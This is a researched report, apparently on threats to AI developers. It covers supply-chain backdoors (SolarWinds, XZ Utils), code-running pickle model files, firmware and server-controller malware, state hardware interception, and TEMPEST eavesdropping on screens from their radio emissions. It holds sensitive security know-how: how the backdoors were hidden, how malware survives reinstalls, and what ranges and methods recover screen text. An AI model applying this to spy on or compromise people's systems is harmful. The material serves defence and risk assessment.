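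The discovery began at FireEye, a security company that used Orion. In late November an alert showed that someone had registered a second phone to receive login codes for an employee's account. FireEye's investigators traced the intrusion to their SolarWinds system but found nothing wrong with it. As GBH (2020) reported, they then took apart more than 4,000 executable files from a SolarWinds update, searched the resulting millions of lines of code, and found the backdoor. Few companies have the staff to do this, so the backdoor might have gone undetected much longer if the attackers had targeted only victims less able to investigate.

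The White House (2021) blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, with "high confidence". It said the attack had let the SVR spy on or potentially disrupt more than 16,000 computer systems. That figure counts exposed systems, whether or not the SVR went on to search them. The White House statement gives no evidence for the attribution, and neither SolarWinds nor CrowdStrike named a culprit in their reports. But the case against Russia is stronger than a government's word alone, because a note added in May 2022 to FireEye's original disclosure, *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020), attributes the activity to APT29, another name for the SVR's hackers.

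### XZ Utils: a maintainer who earned trust

XZ Utils is a free set of tools for compressing files, which Lasse Collin maintained as an unpaid hobby. Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) begins in October 2021, when someone calling themselves Jia Tan sent in a harmless first improvement. Over the following year, several people with no other trace on the internet complained that Collin was too slow and said he should hand over the project. Collin mentioned long-term mental health problems and said that Jia Tan might take on a bigger role. By the end of 2022, Jia Tan could change the code directly. Jia Tan published a first release in March 2023.

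The backdoor appeared in version 5.6.0 on February 24, 2024. Jia Tan had hidden most of it in two compressed files that were supposedly for testing the software. Such test files are often deliberately damaged, so nobody expects to be able to read them. The script that extracted the backdoor and added it to the program was only in the release archive, the package of files that Linux distributions download to build their own copies. Collin confirmed on the website of Tukaani, the project's home, that this script was never in the public code repository, so someone could have read all the source code there without learning what the test files were for.

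On several versions of Linux, including Debian and Fedora, the SSH server (the program that lets people log in remotely) indirectly loads part of XZ Utils. The backdoor used this to let whoever held a secret key run commands on the machine without logging in. It was therefore most useful on servers, including the kind AI companies use to train models.

Andres Freund, a software developer, noticed that remote logins on a test system were using a lot of processing power. In one measurement, a failed login took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He made the discovery public in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024) on March 29, 34 days after the release. By then, the bad versions had reached mainly test editions of Linux. As at SolarWinds, a side effect exposed the attack after code review had failed to catch it. More careful programming might have avoided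 the delay, so it would be unwise to count on similar luck again.

*Build Code is Still Code* (2026) proposes separating the phases of a build so that each can use only the files it needs. The backdoor got into the program only because the build process could fetch it from the test files. If the phase that builds the program can't read those files, the hidden code never reaches the finished program.

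Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was. A few days after the discovery, a system administrator at the Electronic Frontier Foundation told The Intercept (2024) that nothing yet indicated whether the culprit was a state, a hacking group or a rogue developer. More than two years of unpaid work fits an intelligence service better than a criminal gang. But one determined person could also have done it, and the invented helpers needed little more than email accounts.

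### Model files that run code

AI developers routinely download trained models made by strangers, and some model files can run code. For years, users of PyTorch, a popular tool for building AI models, mostly shared models in Python's pickle format. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, and these can call almost any Python function, including one that runs commands on the computer. The code runs while the file loads, before the developer uses the model. Python's documentation warns against loading pickle files from untrusted sources.

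In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs reported finding two models containing malicious code on Hugging Face, a large public library of AI models. The code opened a connection through which an outsider could control the computer that loaded the model. Hugging Face's scanner had not flagged either model. The files were damaged, but the malicious instructions came first, so Python ran them before reaching the damaged part.

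Hugging Face's safetensors format prevents this because its files contain no instructions to run, only the model's numbers and a short description of their names, types and dimensions. PyTorch instead added a mode that accepts only a limited set of pickle instructions, and made it the default in January 2025. This mode is less secure than safetensors because PyTorch still has to interpret instructions from an untrusted file. A few months later, PyTorch's developers disclosed a flaw, CVE-2025-32434, that let a malicious file run code even in this mode in earlier versions. Safetensors does not protect developers who also agree to run Python code supplied with the model, or those who load a model that someone has trained to misbehave.

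### Below the operating system

Thompson warned that hidden code becomes harder to detect at lower levels of the machine. When a computer turns on, firmware on a motherboard chip runs first and starts the operating system. Malware in that firmware can act before any antivirus program loads.

In September 2018, the Slovak security company ESET described LoJax, the first such malware known from a real attack. Attackers had written it to the motherboard chip of at least one victim's computer, and it reinstalled a backdoor in Windows every time the computer started. ESET attributed it to Fancy Bear, a group that US prosecutors had linked to Russian military intelligence that July. Secure Boot, a feature that checks signatures before running startup code, could have blocked LoJax because it lacked a valid signature.

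BlackLotus, which ESET analysed in March 2023, bypassed Secure Boot even on fully updated Windows 11 machines. It exploited a flaw that Microsoft had fixed more than a year earlier. Computers still accepted the old, flawed startup programs because their signatures remained valid, so the attackers included copies with the malware. BlackLotus hides among the startup files on the disk, so it is not strictly firmware malware. Criminals advertised it for $5,000, so getting it did not require a state's resources.

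Disks have firmware too, and in 2015 the Russian security company Kaspersky described a tool that could rewrite the firmware of disks from about a dozen brands and create hidden storage on them. Kaspersky called the tool's users the Equation Group and did not name a country, but a former employee of the US National Security Agency (NSA) told Reuters that the analysis was correct. Kaspersky found the tool on very few machines.

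These samples leave little doubt that such malware works, but they don't reliably show how common it is. Most security software checks files on the disk and barely checks firmware. Kaspersky's low count could mean that the attackers saved the tool for important targets or that they hid it well.

The most worrying firmware for AI companies may be in their servers. A server usually contains a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that lets administrators restart the server or reinstall its software remotely, even when the main machine is off. In March 2025 the security company Eclypsium disclosed CVE-2024-54085, a flaw in widely used controller software from AMI. Anyone who could reach the controller over a network could take it over without a password, then install malware or permanently disable the server. Eclypsium confirmed the flaw on server models including HPE's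 Cray XD670, which holds eight Nvidia chips for AI training.

In June 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of flaws that attackers have used. CISA did not identify the attackers or victims, so the listing is not evidence of an attack on an AI company. A company that keeps its controllers on a separate, closed network is much less exposed, because an attacker would have to get into that network first.

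### Intercepted shipments and the disputed Supermicro chip

The best public evidence that a state has tampered with hardware on its way to a customer is an internal NSA document from June 2010, which the former contractor Edward Snowden leaked and the journalist Glenn Greenwald published in 2014. It describes how NSA staff intercepted shipments of servers and routers, took them to a secret location, installed implants that would connect back to the agency, repackaged the devices and sent them on. Photographs in the document show people opening a box from the network company Cisco. The German magazine Der Spiegel had published a catalogue of NSA implants in December 2013, including some for firmware and cables.

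The people who did the work wrote this description for their colleagues, so it is strong evidence that the interceptions took place. However, it is now 16 years old, does not include the number of shipments they opened, and does not prove that other states do the same.

In October 2018, Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese military operatives had got factories to add tiny spy chips to motherboards made for Supermicro, a US server company. It cited 17 unnamed sources and said Apple and Amazon had found the chips. Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied the story in unusual detail. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt the companies' denials. Supermicro hired an outside firm, which tested its motherboards and found no malicious hardware. Bloomberg stood by the story and published a longer one in 2021 that added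 claims about tampered firmware.

Bloomberg's story about the Supermicro chips is probably wrong, at least in its details. It reported that almost 30 companies were affected, and any of them could have shown a chip to an independent laboratory, but nobody has publicly produced one. Bloomberg's 17 unnamed sources may have been honest and still misunderstood secret briefings, so their accounts are weaker evidence than a motherboard that outsiders could examine. The companies' denials are not conclusive either, since the companies had a commercial interest in denying the story and Supermicro chose its own investigators.

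Hardware tampering is a risk whether or not Bloomberg was right. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report by the think tank IAPS that drew on 21 experts, lists tampering with hardware before installation among the neglected threats to AI data centres. It includes cables, cooling and power systems as well as computers, and notes that these data centres depend on some parts made in China.

### What reinstalling or replacing a machine removes

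A developer who suspects an infection will usually erase the machine and reinstall the operating system, but whether this works depends on where the malware is.

| Location of the malware | Reinstall the operating system | Replace the disk | Replace the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary files, as in the package attacks | Removes it, if the disk is erased first | Removes it | Removes it |
| Startup files on the disk (BlackLotus) | Removes it only if the startup partition is erased too | Removes it | Removes it |
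| Disk firmware (Equation Group) | Does not remove it | Removes it | Removes it |
| Motherboard firmware (LoJax) | Does not remove it | Does not remove it | Removes it |
| Server management controller | Does not remove it | Does not remove it | Removes it |
| Added or altered hardware | Does not remove it | Removes it only if it is in the disk | Removes it, unless someone tampers with the new machine too |
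| A poisoned program or build tool (SolarWinds, XZ Utils) | Comes back with the same version | Comes back with the same version | Comes back with the same version |

Rewriting the motherboard's firmware can also remove LoJax and is cheaper than buying a new computer. But malware that controls the firmware may be able to interfere with the update. In 2021 the Iranian security company Amnpardaz described malware that infected the management controllers of HPE servers and blocked firmware updates while making them appear to succeed. Writing directly to the chip with separate equipment is safer, but few individual developers can do it. Someone with one laptop and good reason to fear being hacked by a state may find it more practical to replace the laptop.

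Replacing a machine doesn't help against a poisoned program until the developer has a clean version to install, and old copies can survive for years. Binarly's *Persistent Risk* (2025) found the XZ backdoor in more than 35 images on Docker Hub, a public library of ready-made software environments, over a year after Freund's warning. Some contained OpenCV, a popular computer-vision library. Binarly had searched only a small part of the site, so the true number is probably higher. The danger is limited because an attacker would need the secret key and a network connection to a copy running an SSH server. Debian's maintainers left the affected Debian images online after Binarly asked them to remove them, so a developer who builds on one today would put the backdoor on a new machine.

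## What government records show about spying on electronic emissions

Replacing a computer doesn't help much against a spy who records its emissions from the next building, because the new one gives off emissions too. The US government has worried about this kind of spying since the Second World War. Some of its records on the subject are now public, though most are old and parts of them are blacked out.

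### Why equipment leaks

A changing electric current gives off radio waves. Computers switch currents on and off millions or billions of times a second, in patterns that depend on the data, so the waves can carry information about it. Engineers call such signals compromising emanations. Long cables add to the problem because they act as antennas.

Cable makers can limit the leak. A USB cable carries its data as two opposite signals on a pair of twisted wires, so their emissions largely cancel, and faster cables also have a metal shield. *Keystroke Detection by Exploiting Unintended RF Emission from Repaired USB Keyboards* (Bari, Xie and colleagues, 2025) found that an ordinary repair can undo this protection. The researchers cut USB, power and display cables and rejoined the wires, and each joint acted as a tiny antenna. They found no significant emission from an intact USB cable, but could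 detect the repaired cables from more than 4 metres away. Wrapping the joint in eight layers of aluminium foil reduced the emission by up to 30 decibels, a factor of 1,000 in power, but did not eliminate it. A US intelligence research agency funded the work because staff at remote government sites abroad may have to mend a cable rather than buy a new one.

A machine's signals can also leave the building along power lines, telephone lines or water pipes. The NSA's *TEMPEST*, an article written for the agency's own staff in 1972 and declassified in 2007, puts the range at half a mile or more through the air in some cases, and a mile or more along a conductor. Those figures describe electromechanical machines with relays and motors, so they are a poor guide to a modern laptop.

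In open air, a radio signal's strength is inversely proportional to distance, so at ten times the distance it is a tenth as strong and delivers a hundredth of the power. Walls weaken it further. Noise from other electronics, nature and the receiver itself ultimately limits the range. Once the signal is well below the noise, amplifying it doesn't make it clearer, because the noise is amplified too.

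Kuhn, in *Security Limits for Compromising Emanations*, put these factors into one formula for the ratio of signal to noise that an eavesdropper gets:

S/N = (E × G_a × G_p) / (a_d × a_w × E_n × f_r)

E is the strength of the signal close to the device. A directional antenna (G_a) and signal processing (G_p) make the signal easier to recover, while distance (a_d), walls (a_w), radio noise at the antenna (E_n) and noise in the receiver (f_r) make it harder.

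Kuhn gives the example of an eavesdropper 30 metres from a screen in quiet countryside. Distance and a wall or two weaken the signal by about 35 decibels. A group of six television-style antennas, small enough to hide behind a window or in a van, recovers 16 of those. Averaging 32 successive frames recovers another 15, because a screen redraws the same image many times a second and the image adds up faster than the random noise does. An eavesdropper can therefore make up most of the loss if the signal repeats, but averaging doesn't help recover a key that someone presses only once.

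Ordinary limits on radio interference are meant to protect neighbours' radio and television reception, and they don't prevent this eavesdropping. Kuhn calculated that stopping the eavesdropper in the example would require limits 61 decibels stricter, or less than a millionth of the power now allowed. Under ideal conditions, an eavesdropper kilometres away could receive the strongest pulses that the ordinary limits allow. This is a worst case, and real equipment seems to leak far less. The devices in Kuhn's successful demonstrations gave off at least 2,000 times less power than the limits permit.

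### The cipher machine at Varick Street

During World War II, the US Army and Navy encrypted teletype messages with the 131-B2, a device from the Bell telephone company that mixed each message with random characters from a paper tape. If nobody ever reuses the tape, an enemy who intercepts a message can't decrypt it. But a researcher at Bell Labs noticed that whenever the machine advanced, a spike appeared on an oscilloscope (an instrument that displays voltages) in a distant part of the laboratory. The spikes revealed the unencrypted message.

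Army Signal Corps officers doubted that this would work outside a laboratory and asked Bell for proof. According to the NSA article, Bell's engineers set up in a building on Varick Street in New York, across the road and about 80 feet (24 metres) from a Signal Corps cipher centre. They recorded signals for about an hour. Three or four hours later, they had recovered about 75% of the text the centre had been processing.

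The Crypto Museum, an online collection on cipher machines, explains how the spikes revealed the text. The teletype represented each character with five relays, which did not all switch at the same instant, so an eavesdropper could tell which ones had moved. Engineers later made the relays switch together, so that each character produced a single spike. But the spike's height varied with the character, and analysts could still read it quickly.

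The article is good evidence that the Varick Street test took place, because its author was writing in secret for colleagues and had little reason to invent an embarrassing failure. But the account dates from almost 30 years after the test, and outsiders cannot check the 75% figure against the original records. The author also says that such a fast result had "rarely been equalled", so it was not typical.

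Bell proposed three remedies. Shielding encloses the equipment in metal to stop signals escaping through the air. Filtering removes stray signals from the power and communication lines. Masking hides the signal among others, for example by running many machines at once. Bell built a shielded and filtered version of the device, but it overheated and was hard to maintain, and the Signal Corps turned it down. The Corps relied on distance instead, telling commanders to control a zone about 100 feet in diameter around their communications centres.

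After the war, the people involved went home and the government largely forgot the problem. The CIA rediscovered it in 1951, when it read messages from the same model of device a quarter of a mile down the signal line. New rules then required cipher centres to either control 200 feet in every direction, run at least ten teletypes at once or obtain a waiver. According to the article, the 200-foot limit was "quite arbitrary". Officials had chosen the largest zone that most stations could realistically guard, and believed that reading signals from beyond it would be extremely difficult.

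TEMPEST was the cover name for this problem. It now refers to the study and control of compromising emanations, and many people also use it for the attacks.

The article describes several signs that other states were listening. In 1962, a US officer in Japan found a hidden antenna under the eaves of a government hospital, about 100 feet from a small American cipher centre. It had disappeared by the next day. All the television antennas on the hospital's roof pointed towards Tokyo except one, which was aimed at the centre. In 1964, Americans found more than 40 microphones in their Moscow embassy, along with a metal grid buried in the ceiling above the communications area. These finds make it likely that someone was trying to collect emissions, but they don't show whether anyone managed to read a message.

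### Implants in the Moscow embassy's typewriters

The best-documented Soviet success of this period used planted bugs, though it is easy to mistake for a TEMPEST attack. *Learning from the Enemy* (Maneki, 2012), a history published by the NSA, describes how the agency discovered in 1984 that Soviet agents had bugged IBM electric typewriters at the US embassy in Moscow. A friendly government had found a different Soviet device in its own embassy and warned the Americans. The NSA secretly replaced about ten tons of equipment and shipped the old machines to the US to X-ray them. Investigators found 16 implants, 13 in Moscow and three at the consulate in Leningrad. The earliest had arrived in 1976.

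An IBM Selectric typed with a small ball covered in letters, whose movement was controlled by six metal arms. The implant, inside a hollow metal bar, sensed how the arms moved for each character. It stored up to eight characters, then sent them by radio to a nearby listening post in a very short burst. The Soviets transmitted the bursts in the same frequency band as their television stations and could switch the implants off remotely when American inspectors were present.

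Maneki defines compromising emanations as unintentional signals, but the implants' radio bursts were deliberate. The sensing stage looks more like a side channel because the implant picked up small magnetic disturbances as the arms moved, though the Soviets had created those disturbances by replacing the original arms with non-magnetic ones that had strong magnets in their tips. The implants never depended on what an ordinary typewriter leaks. They therefore resemble malware that sends data out by radio, and an X-ray could expose them.

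Even an implant did not capture everything typed. It could not detect spaces, backspaces or hyphens, because the typing ball didn't move for them, and it could not always tell letters apart, so Soviet analysts probably had to infer some letters from context. It is unclear how much damage the spying did. The FBI could not establish who had used the machines, because the State Department routinely destroyed such records every two years.

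The implants probably went in while Soviet customs had the typewriters. A skilled technician would have needed about half an hour for each. A state that can do this has little reason to struggle with faint natural emissions, so the Moscow case is at most weak evidence that spies prefer implants when they can get at the equipment. The Soviets distrusted electric typewriters and prohibited their own staff from using them for classified work.

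### Paying for protection without checking the need

*DOD TEMPEST Protection* (1986), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, cites an estimate that the Defense Department alone was spending hundreds of millions of dollars a year on TEMPEST protection. Some of this spending was wasteful. Officials at four Air Force sites required protected equipment for all classified computing without first evaluating whether it was needed. One contractor that did evaluate its needs dropped plans for two shielded rooms and saved about $800,000. Other contractors were processing classified information with no evaluation and no protection. GAO closed its recommendations after the department issued a new classified directive in 1990.

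A review after a 1991 CIA inspector general's report suggested that the government had spent hundreds of millions of dollars protecting against a weakness with a "very low probability of exploitation" inside the United States. *Physical, Technical, and Procedural Security*, a chapter of the Joint Security Commission's 1994 report hosted online by the Federation of American Scientists, describes the review. The commission reasoned that a foreign government would not risk this kind of spying on ground it didn't control, because its people would need expertise, a position close to the target and a lot of time. It recommended dropping most protection at home and keeping it overseas.

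That reasoning may be weaker for an AI company. The commission was considering sites that hold government secrets and have guards and restricted areas, whereas a company in an ordinary office building may not know who rents the floor above.

### The 2026 memorandum and Wyden's request

Senator Ron Wyden asked the Congressional Research Service (CRS), which does research for Congress, what the government was doing about TEMPEST. CRS responded with *Background on TEMPEST* (Jaikaran and Benson, 2026), dated January 27, 2026. *Background on TEMPEST* lists the same four countermeasures: distance, shielding, masking and filtering. Its description of filtering is confusing because it covers both adding radiation or sound to an emission and removing information from it. The NSA's older definition, cleaning stray signals from power and communication lines, is clearer and keeps filtering separate from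 masking. Jaikaran and Benson also write that an antenna could pick up emissions from up to a mile away, but their source for the examples is a private website, so the figure deserves little weight.

Jaikaran and Benson of CRS found no uniform policy across the federal government, but they used only unclassified and declassified documents, so a secret one could exist. The Defense and Energy Departments mention TEMPEST in their rules, but it is unclear how far either department applies those rules or checks compliance. No general federal law requires makers of consumer electronics to address spying on emissions.

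The memorandum concludes that ordinary hacking works so well that attackers rarely need to collect emissions. This fits the package attacks, in which one malicious download could steal credentials from many companies at once. A foreign intelligence service may still prefer emissions in some situations, because collecting them is passive and doesn't require putting malware on a device, where someone might find it. Someone does have to bring a receiver within range, though it can stay outside the victim's walls, so the memorandum overstates the advantage when it adds that this method avoids the need for a nearby sensor.

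The memorandum also recommends encryption, since an eavesdropper who picks up encrypted data learns nothing useful. Encryption protects stored files and data moving between machines, but not what is on a developer's screen, which has to be readable. Jaikaran and Benson say data centres are in a better position because they keep outsiders at a distance and run many machines at once, which masks the signal of each. If so, radio eavesdropping is a bigger risk at an engineer's desk than at the servers that hold the model weights.

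On March 4, Wyden and Representative Shontel Brown asked GAO to investigate. In their letter (Office of Senator Ron Wyden, 2026), they warned that spies could use these methods to steal important technology from US companies. They asked how large the threat is, how well the government protects its own information, and what more it could safely make public. They also asked what it would cost manufacturers to build in protection and whether the law should require them to. They wrote that criminals and private investigators could now use the methods too, because academics have published some of them, but they cited no case of either doing so. GAO does not appear to have published a report in response yet.

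### What remains secret

The government still withholds the emission limits that protected equipment must meet, the numbers that would matter most to a company trying to protect itself. Kuhn reported in 2005 that freedom-of-information requests had produced definitions and well-known test methods, but not the limits. The CRS researchers could not find public technical specifications in 2026. Without the limits, outsiders can't work out what range the NSA thinks a capable enemy could achieve. The ranges in the 1972 article are more than 50 years old, and censors removed most of its last pages. The NSA also objected that GAO's 1986 report would harm the TEMPEST program, although GAO could show that the information was available from unclassified sources.

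It is also unknown how often states use the method. None of these records identifies a document that a foreign service read from the natural emissions of an American machine. This is weak evidence against the threat, because a passive receiver leaves no trace on the computer or in its logs, and a government that caught one might keep quiet to avoid revealing how it did so. The Joint Security Commission could point to decades of inspections that had turned up few bugs inside the United States, but inspectors who search a secure room for bugs would not find an antenna in a neighbour's apartment.

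Spending on shielding is not much better as evidence. It shows that officials believed the attack was possible, and after Varick Street they had good reason to. But many of them bought shielding because rules required it, without asking whether anyone was likely to listen. Shielding may also have deterred spies, in which case attacks could be rare at protected sites and more common at unprotected ones, such as private companies' offices. Outsiders learned that the NSA intercepts hardware shipments only because someone leaked its documents, and they might need a similar leak to learn how often any state collects emissions.

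## Experiments on reading a screen from its radio emissions

Governments keep their measurements secret, but researchers outside government have published experiments on reading screens from their radio emissions since 1985. They usually describe their equipment in detail, and some release their recordings and software, so others can check the results. Researchers mostly study screens because a screen's signal repeats, which makes it much easier to recover.

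### From picture to radio signal and back

A computer sends a picture to the screen one pixel (dot) at a time, from left to right along each line and then down to the next. One complete picture is a frame. The pixel rate is the number of pixels sent each second:

pixel rate = total pixels per line × total lines per frame × frames per second

The totals include blanking, the short gaps after each line and frame when the cable carries no picture. A full-HD screen shows 1920 × 1080 pixels, but the cable carries 2200 × 1125 (Fernández, Martínez and colleagues, *Deep-TEMPEST*, 2024). At 60 frames a second, the pixel rate is 2200 × 1125 × 60 = 148.5 million pixels a second, so each pixel lasts just under seven billionths of a second.

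The cable radiates as the pixels change, and the picture information repeats around every multiple of the pixel rate. For full HD, these multiples are 148.5 MHz, 297 MHz, 445.5 MHz and so on. In theory, perfectly rectangular pulses have no energy at exactly these frequencies, but *Pre-Characterization of Electromagnetic Side-Channel Leakage Using Publicly Available Information* (Teodoro, Vieira and Queiroz, 2026) explains that real electronics distort the pulses enough to leak there. An eavesdropper can therefore choose the multiple with the least interference from local broadcasters.

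To rebuild the picture, a program cuts the recording into pieces exactly one line long and stacks them. If the pieces are slightly too long or too short, the picture slants. The program finds the right length by comparing the recording with a delayed copy of itself, since the two match best when the delay is one frame. In one experiment in Kuhn's *Electromagnetic Eavesdropping Risks of Flat-Panel Displays* (2004), the frame rate had to be correct to at least seven digits.

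Averaging frames depends on this precise timing. Adding up N frames makes the picture N times as strong but random noise only about √N times as strong, so sixteen times as many frames make the picture four times clearer. In *Electromagnetic eavesdropping on computers*, Kuhn (2002) reports that a character-recognition program read a paragraph almost perfectly from 256 averaged frames, captured from a monitor 3 metres away. With 16 frames, it read "The quick brown fox" as "Ihc quick bcown fox". A screen running at 60 frames a second sends 256 frames in just over four seconds. A developer reading code often leaves the screen unchanged for longer than that, but scrolling blurs the average.

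### Why HDMI is harder to read than VGA

VGA, the older standard for connecting monitors, sends red, green and blue as separate voltages, which are higher for brighter pixels. The leaked signal therefore follows the picture fairly closely. HDMI sends the brightness of each colour as an eight-bit number, which it first converts to ten bits in two steps. The first step reduces the number of changes between 0 and 1. The second inverts the bits of some numbers so that the cable carries about as many zeros as ones. The monitor uses the two extra bits to reverse these steps.

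Like USB, HDMI limits its emissions by sending opposite signals down pairs of wires. Fernández and colleagues explain that the two wires are never perfectly synchronised, so a short pulse escapes when a bit changes. An eavesdropper mainly receives these changes, which have little to do with brightness, so two almost identical greys can produce very different signals.

The balancing step causes a further problem for the eavesdropper, because the same colour can produce different ten-bit words depending on what came before it. Kuhn calculated that a plain black area repeats a cycle of nine words and a white one a cycle of seven. A plain background therefore looks striped in the intercepted image, and text can disappear among the stripes.

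HDMI is also very fast. At ten bits per pixel, a full-HD cable carries almost 1.5 billion bits a second for each colour. The receiver that Fernández and colleagues used takes at most 50 million samples a second, so each sample would mix about 30 bits of every colour. So the eavesdropper can't recover individual bits and has to work out which picture most probably produced the samples. A receiver with enough bandwidth costs over $25,000, which a state could easily afford, but it would also pick up more interference.

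### From a television set to software radio

*Electromagnetic Radiation from Video Display Units* (1985) describes how Van Eck, who worked for the Dutch telephone company, read computer monitors with an ordinary television. Monitors of the time drew their pictures much as televisions did, so the television lacked only the timing signals that mark the start of each line and frame. Van Eck generated these with about $15 worth of parts. The television showed a clear picture from about 50 metres if the monitor had a plastic case and about 10 metres if it had a metal one. Van Eck estimated that a better antenna and frequency would extend these ranges to 1 kilometre and 200 metres respectively.

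The team also tried this outside the laboratory. From a car park, they photographed text from a word processor inside a building. For a BBC programme, they drove around London in a van with a 10-metre mast, and nobody asked what they were doing.

Flat-panel displays can also be read from their radio emissions, although many people assumed they were safe because they don't amplify the picture signal to several hundred volts as cathode-ray monitors did. Kuhn tested a Toshiba laptop and could read text from a single frame at 3 metres. The signal came from the 30-centimetre cable that ran through the hinge to the panel, which itself emitted very little. Kuhn then put the antenna 10 metres away, with two offices and three plasterboard walls in between, and averaged 12 frames, which took 160 milliseconds to record. The text in a terminal window was easy to read, although more than a hundred other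 computers were running in the building.

Kuhn used a receiver designed for official TEMPEST tests, a type that cost £30,000 to £100,000 and was subject to export controls. Prices soon fell, and *Eavesdropping attacks on computer displays* (2006) notes that a circuit board costing a few hundred euros could replace signal-processing equipment that had once filled a large rack. Eavesdroppers can now use a software-defined radio, in which a computer program does most of the signal processing, and free software that rebuilds the picture.

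### Deep-TEMPEST

Fernández and colleagues, at the University of the Republic in Uruguay, used a neural network to turn the distorted HDMI signal back into a picture. They connected an antenna to filters, an amplifier and a small software-defined radio, and recorded a monitor with 1600 × 900 pixels. They put the antenna "somewhat close" to the cable but don't give the distance. They aimed to improve the picture from a signal they could already receive, so the experiment provides very little evidence about range.

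The researchers trained the network on pairs of images, one showing what the monitor had displayed and the other what the radio had received. Recording real pairs is slow, so they also wrote a program that simulates the cable and the receiver. Of the 3,491 pairs, 1,302 were real recordings, and 300 of those were kept for the final test. The images showed online shops, other web pages and conference papers.

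The researchers measured errors by running character recognition on the original and recovered images and counting the characters that differed. The existing software alone got 92% of characters wrong. A network trained only on simulations got about half wrong, one trained only on real recordings got 35% wrong, and one trained on simulations and then on real recordings got 30% wrong. With that last approach, a tenth of the real training recordings was enough to bring the error down to 35%, so a spy could do most of the preparation without being near any monitor.

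The effect of a 30% error rate depends on the text. Fernández and colleagues argue that a person could fill in most of the missing letters, which is plausible for English prose, and a language model could probably do it too. Guessing from context wouldn't work for a random password or access key, because the other characters give no clue to a missing one. If errors occurred independently, the chance of reading a 40-character key correctly would be less than one in a million. Code and mathematics are probably somewhere in between. The network often failed on symbols such as τ and π, which were rare in its training images.

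### HDMI at 12 metres

Erdeljan and Kuhn (2025), in *Multiband Pixel Colour Classification from HDMI Emissions*, provide better evidence about distance. They put their antenna 12 metres from an HDMI cable in the corridor of an ordinary office building at Cambridge. They made six recordings at neighbouring frequencies, averaged 30 frames in each, and aligned them so that every pixel had six sets of measurements. A program then grouped pixels that gave similar signals.

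This still left the stripes caused by HDMI's balancing step. The program dealt with them by looking for groups that kept following one another in a cycle and treating each cycle as a single colour. Some words that had been lost in the stripes, including "Wastebasket", became readable. Erdeljan and Kuhn call the results "far from perfect" and don't give an error rate.

They also chose a screen that was easy to eavesdrop on, with only 640 × 480 pixels and a pixel rate of 25.2 million a second, about a sixth of the rate for full HD. Their receiver, a laboratory signal analyser, could take more than two samples per pixel. At full HD, a receiver taking 50 million samples a second gets about one sample for every three pixels, so a letter six pixels wide gets only two samples across its width in each frame.

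Detecting a screen is much easier than reading it. In *Long Range Detection of Emanation from HDMI Cables* (2023), Bari, Roy Chowdhury and Sen trained a neural network to recognise HDMI emissions in an office corridor at Purdue University. The network was almost always right up to 16 metres and about 95% accurate at 22.5 metres. At 16 metres it could also tell a still picture from a video 92% of the time. But they sampled the signal only 4 million times a second, far too slowly to read small text.

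They describe 22.5 metres as the longest range at which anyone had detected HDMI emissions. This seems wrong, because Fernández and colleagues list a 2020 paper by De Meulemeester, Scheers and Vandenbosch about eavesdropping on a high-definition display from 80 metres. Neither 12 nor 22.5 metres should be treated as a safe distance.

### Phones

Phones use less power than monitors and have shorter cables, so they leak less. Liu, Samwel and colleagues, in *Screen Gleaning* (2021), held a magnetic probe less than a centimetre from an iPhone 6s displaying a six-digit security code. A person usually couldn't read the resulting image, but a neural network identified 89.8% of the digits and got the whole code right about half the time.

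Liu and colleagues imagine a spy who hides the antenna under a magazine on the victim's desk. When they put 70 magazine pages between the probe and an iPhone 6, the share of digits the network read correctly fell from over 40% to 14%, barely better than guessing. With an Honor 6X, which leaked more, the network still read 66% correctly through 200 pages. It also read 62% of digits correctly on a second iPhone 6 that it hadn't trained on.

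The results varied a lot between recording sessions. With other phones nearby, the network did better on the iPhone 6 than it had without them, so the small differences between these tests mean little. The effect of distance is much clearer, and it makes this attack impractical for anyone without access to the desk.

### The 2026 experiments

Three papers from a group of Brazilian researchers examine how much easier the attack becomes when the eavesdropper already knows details of the screen. They study Brazil's voting machines, whose display specifications and voting page are public. Teodoro and colleagues used the page to work out its signal pattern before recording anything. *Fast Frame Rate Estimation in Electromagnetic Side-Channel Attacks on Public Systems* (Isaluski, Teodoro and colleagues, 2026) uses the known resolution to narrow the frame rate to four standard values. The program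 checked only delays corresponding closely to those rates and found the right one in 0.30 seconds, compared with 0.67 seconds for the usual method, a difference that would hardly matter to someone spying on an office for weeks.

In *Coordinated Electromagnetic Side-Channel Attacks for Voter-Ballot Linking* (2026), Hyeda, Cardoso and colleagues displayed the voting page on an ordinary VGA monitor and recovered the selected number through a masonry wall. They tried five frequencies for about two seconds each before finding a good one. The antenna was only 45 centimetres from the monitor, and they didn't test a real voting machine.

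In *Injected and Leaked*, Yan, Shao and colleagues (2026) take a more active approach, aiming a radio wave at a device and listening to what comes back. Amplifiers and similar parts don't respond in exact proportion to their input, so their output includes a small amount of the input squared. If the input is the secret signal s plus the injected wave c, its square is s² + 2sc + c². The middle term is the secret signal carried on the injected wave, at a frequency that travels well through the air.

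With this method, they recovered understandable speech from headphones up to 30 metres away. They didn't try it on screens. The method is meant for slow signals such as sound, which hardly radiate by themselves, whereas a screen cable already radiates at hundreds of megahertz. For an AI company, the more immediate danger is that someone could listen to a researcher's calls. The eavesdropper would have to transmit a radio signal, though, which a defender monitoring the spectrum might notice.

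States have also long been able to strengthen a weak signal with implants that reflect a radio beam. According to *Reflecthernet* (2026), the leaked NSA catalogue included implants of this kind that could recover the picture from a VGA connection. Someone has to install the implant first, as with the Moscow typewriters.

### Results side by side

| Experiment | Target | Distance | Equipment | Prior knowledge | Errors |
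|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Eck | Cathode-ray monitors | 50 m (plastic case), 10 m (metal case) | Television with extra timing parts | Approximate timing | Clear picture, no rate given |
| Kuhn | Laptop | 10 m, three plasterboard walls | Specialised TEMPEST receiver | Approximate frame rate | Readable text, no rate given |
| Liu and colleagues | iPhone 6s | Under 1 cm | Magnetic probe, software-defined radio | Six digits in a known place and font | 10% of digits, about half of whole codes |
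| Bari and colleagues | HDMI cables | 22.5 m | Software-defined radio | Examples of HDMI emissions | 5%, for detection only |
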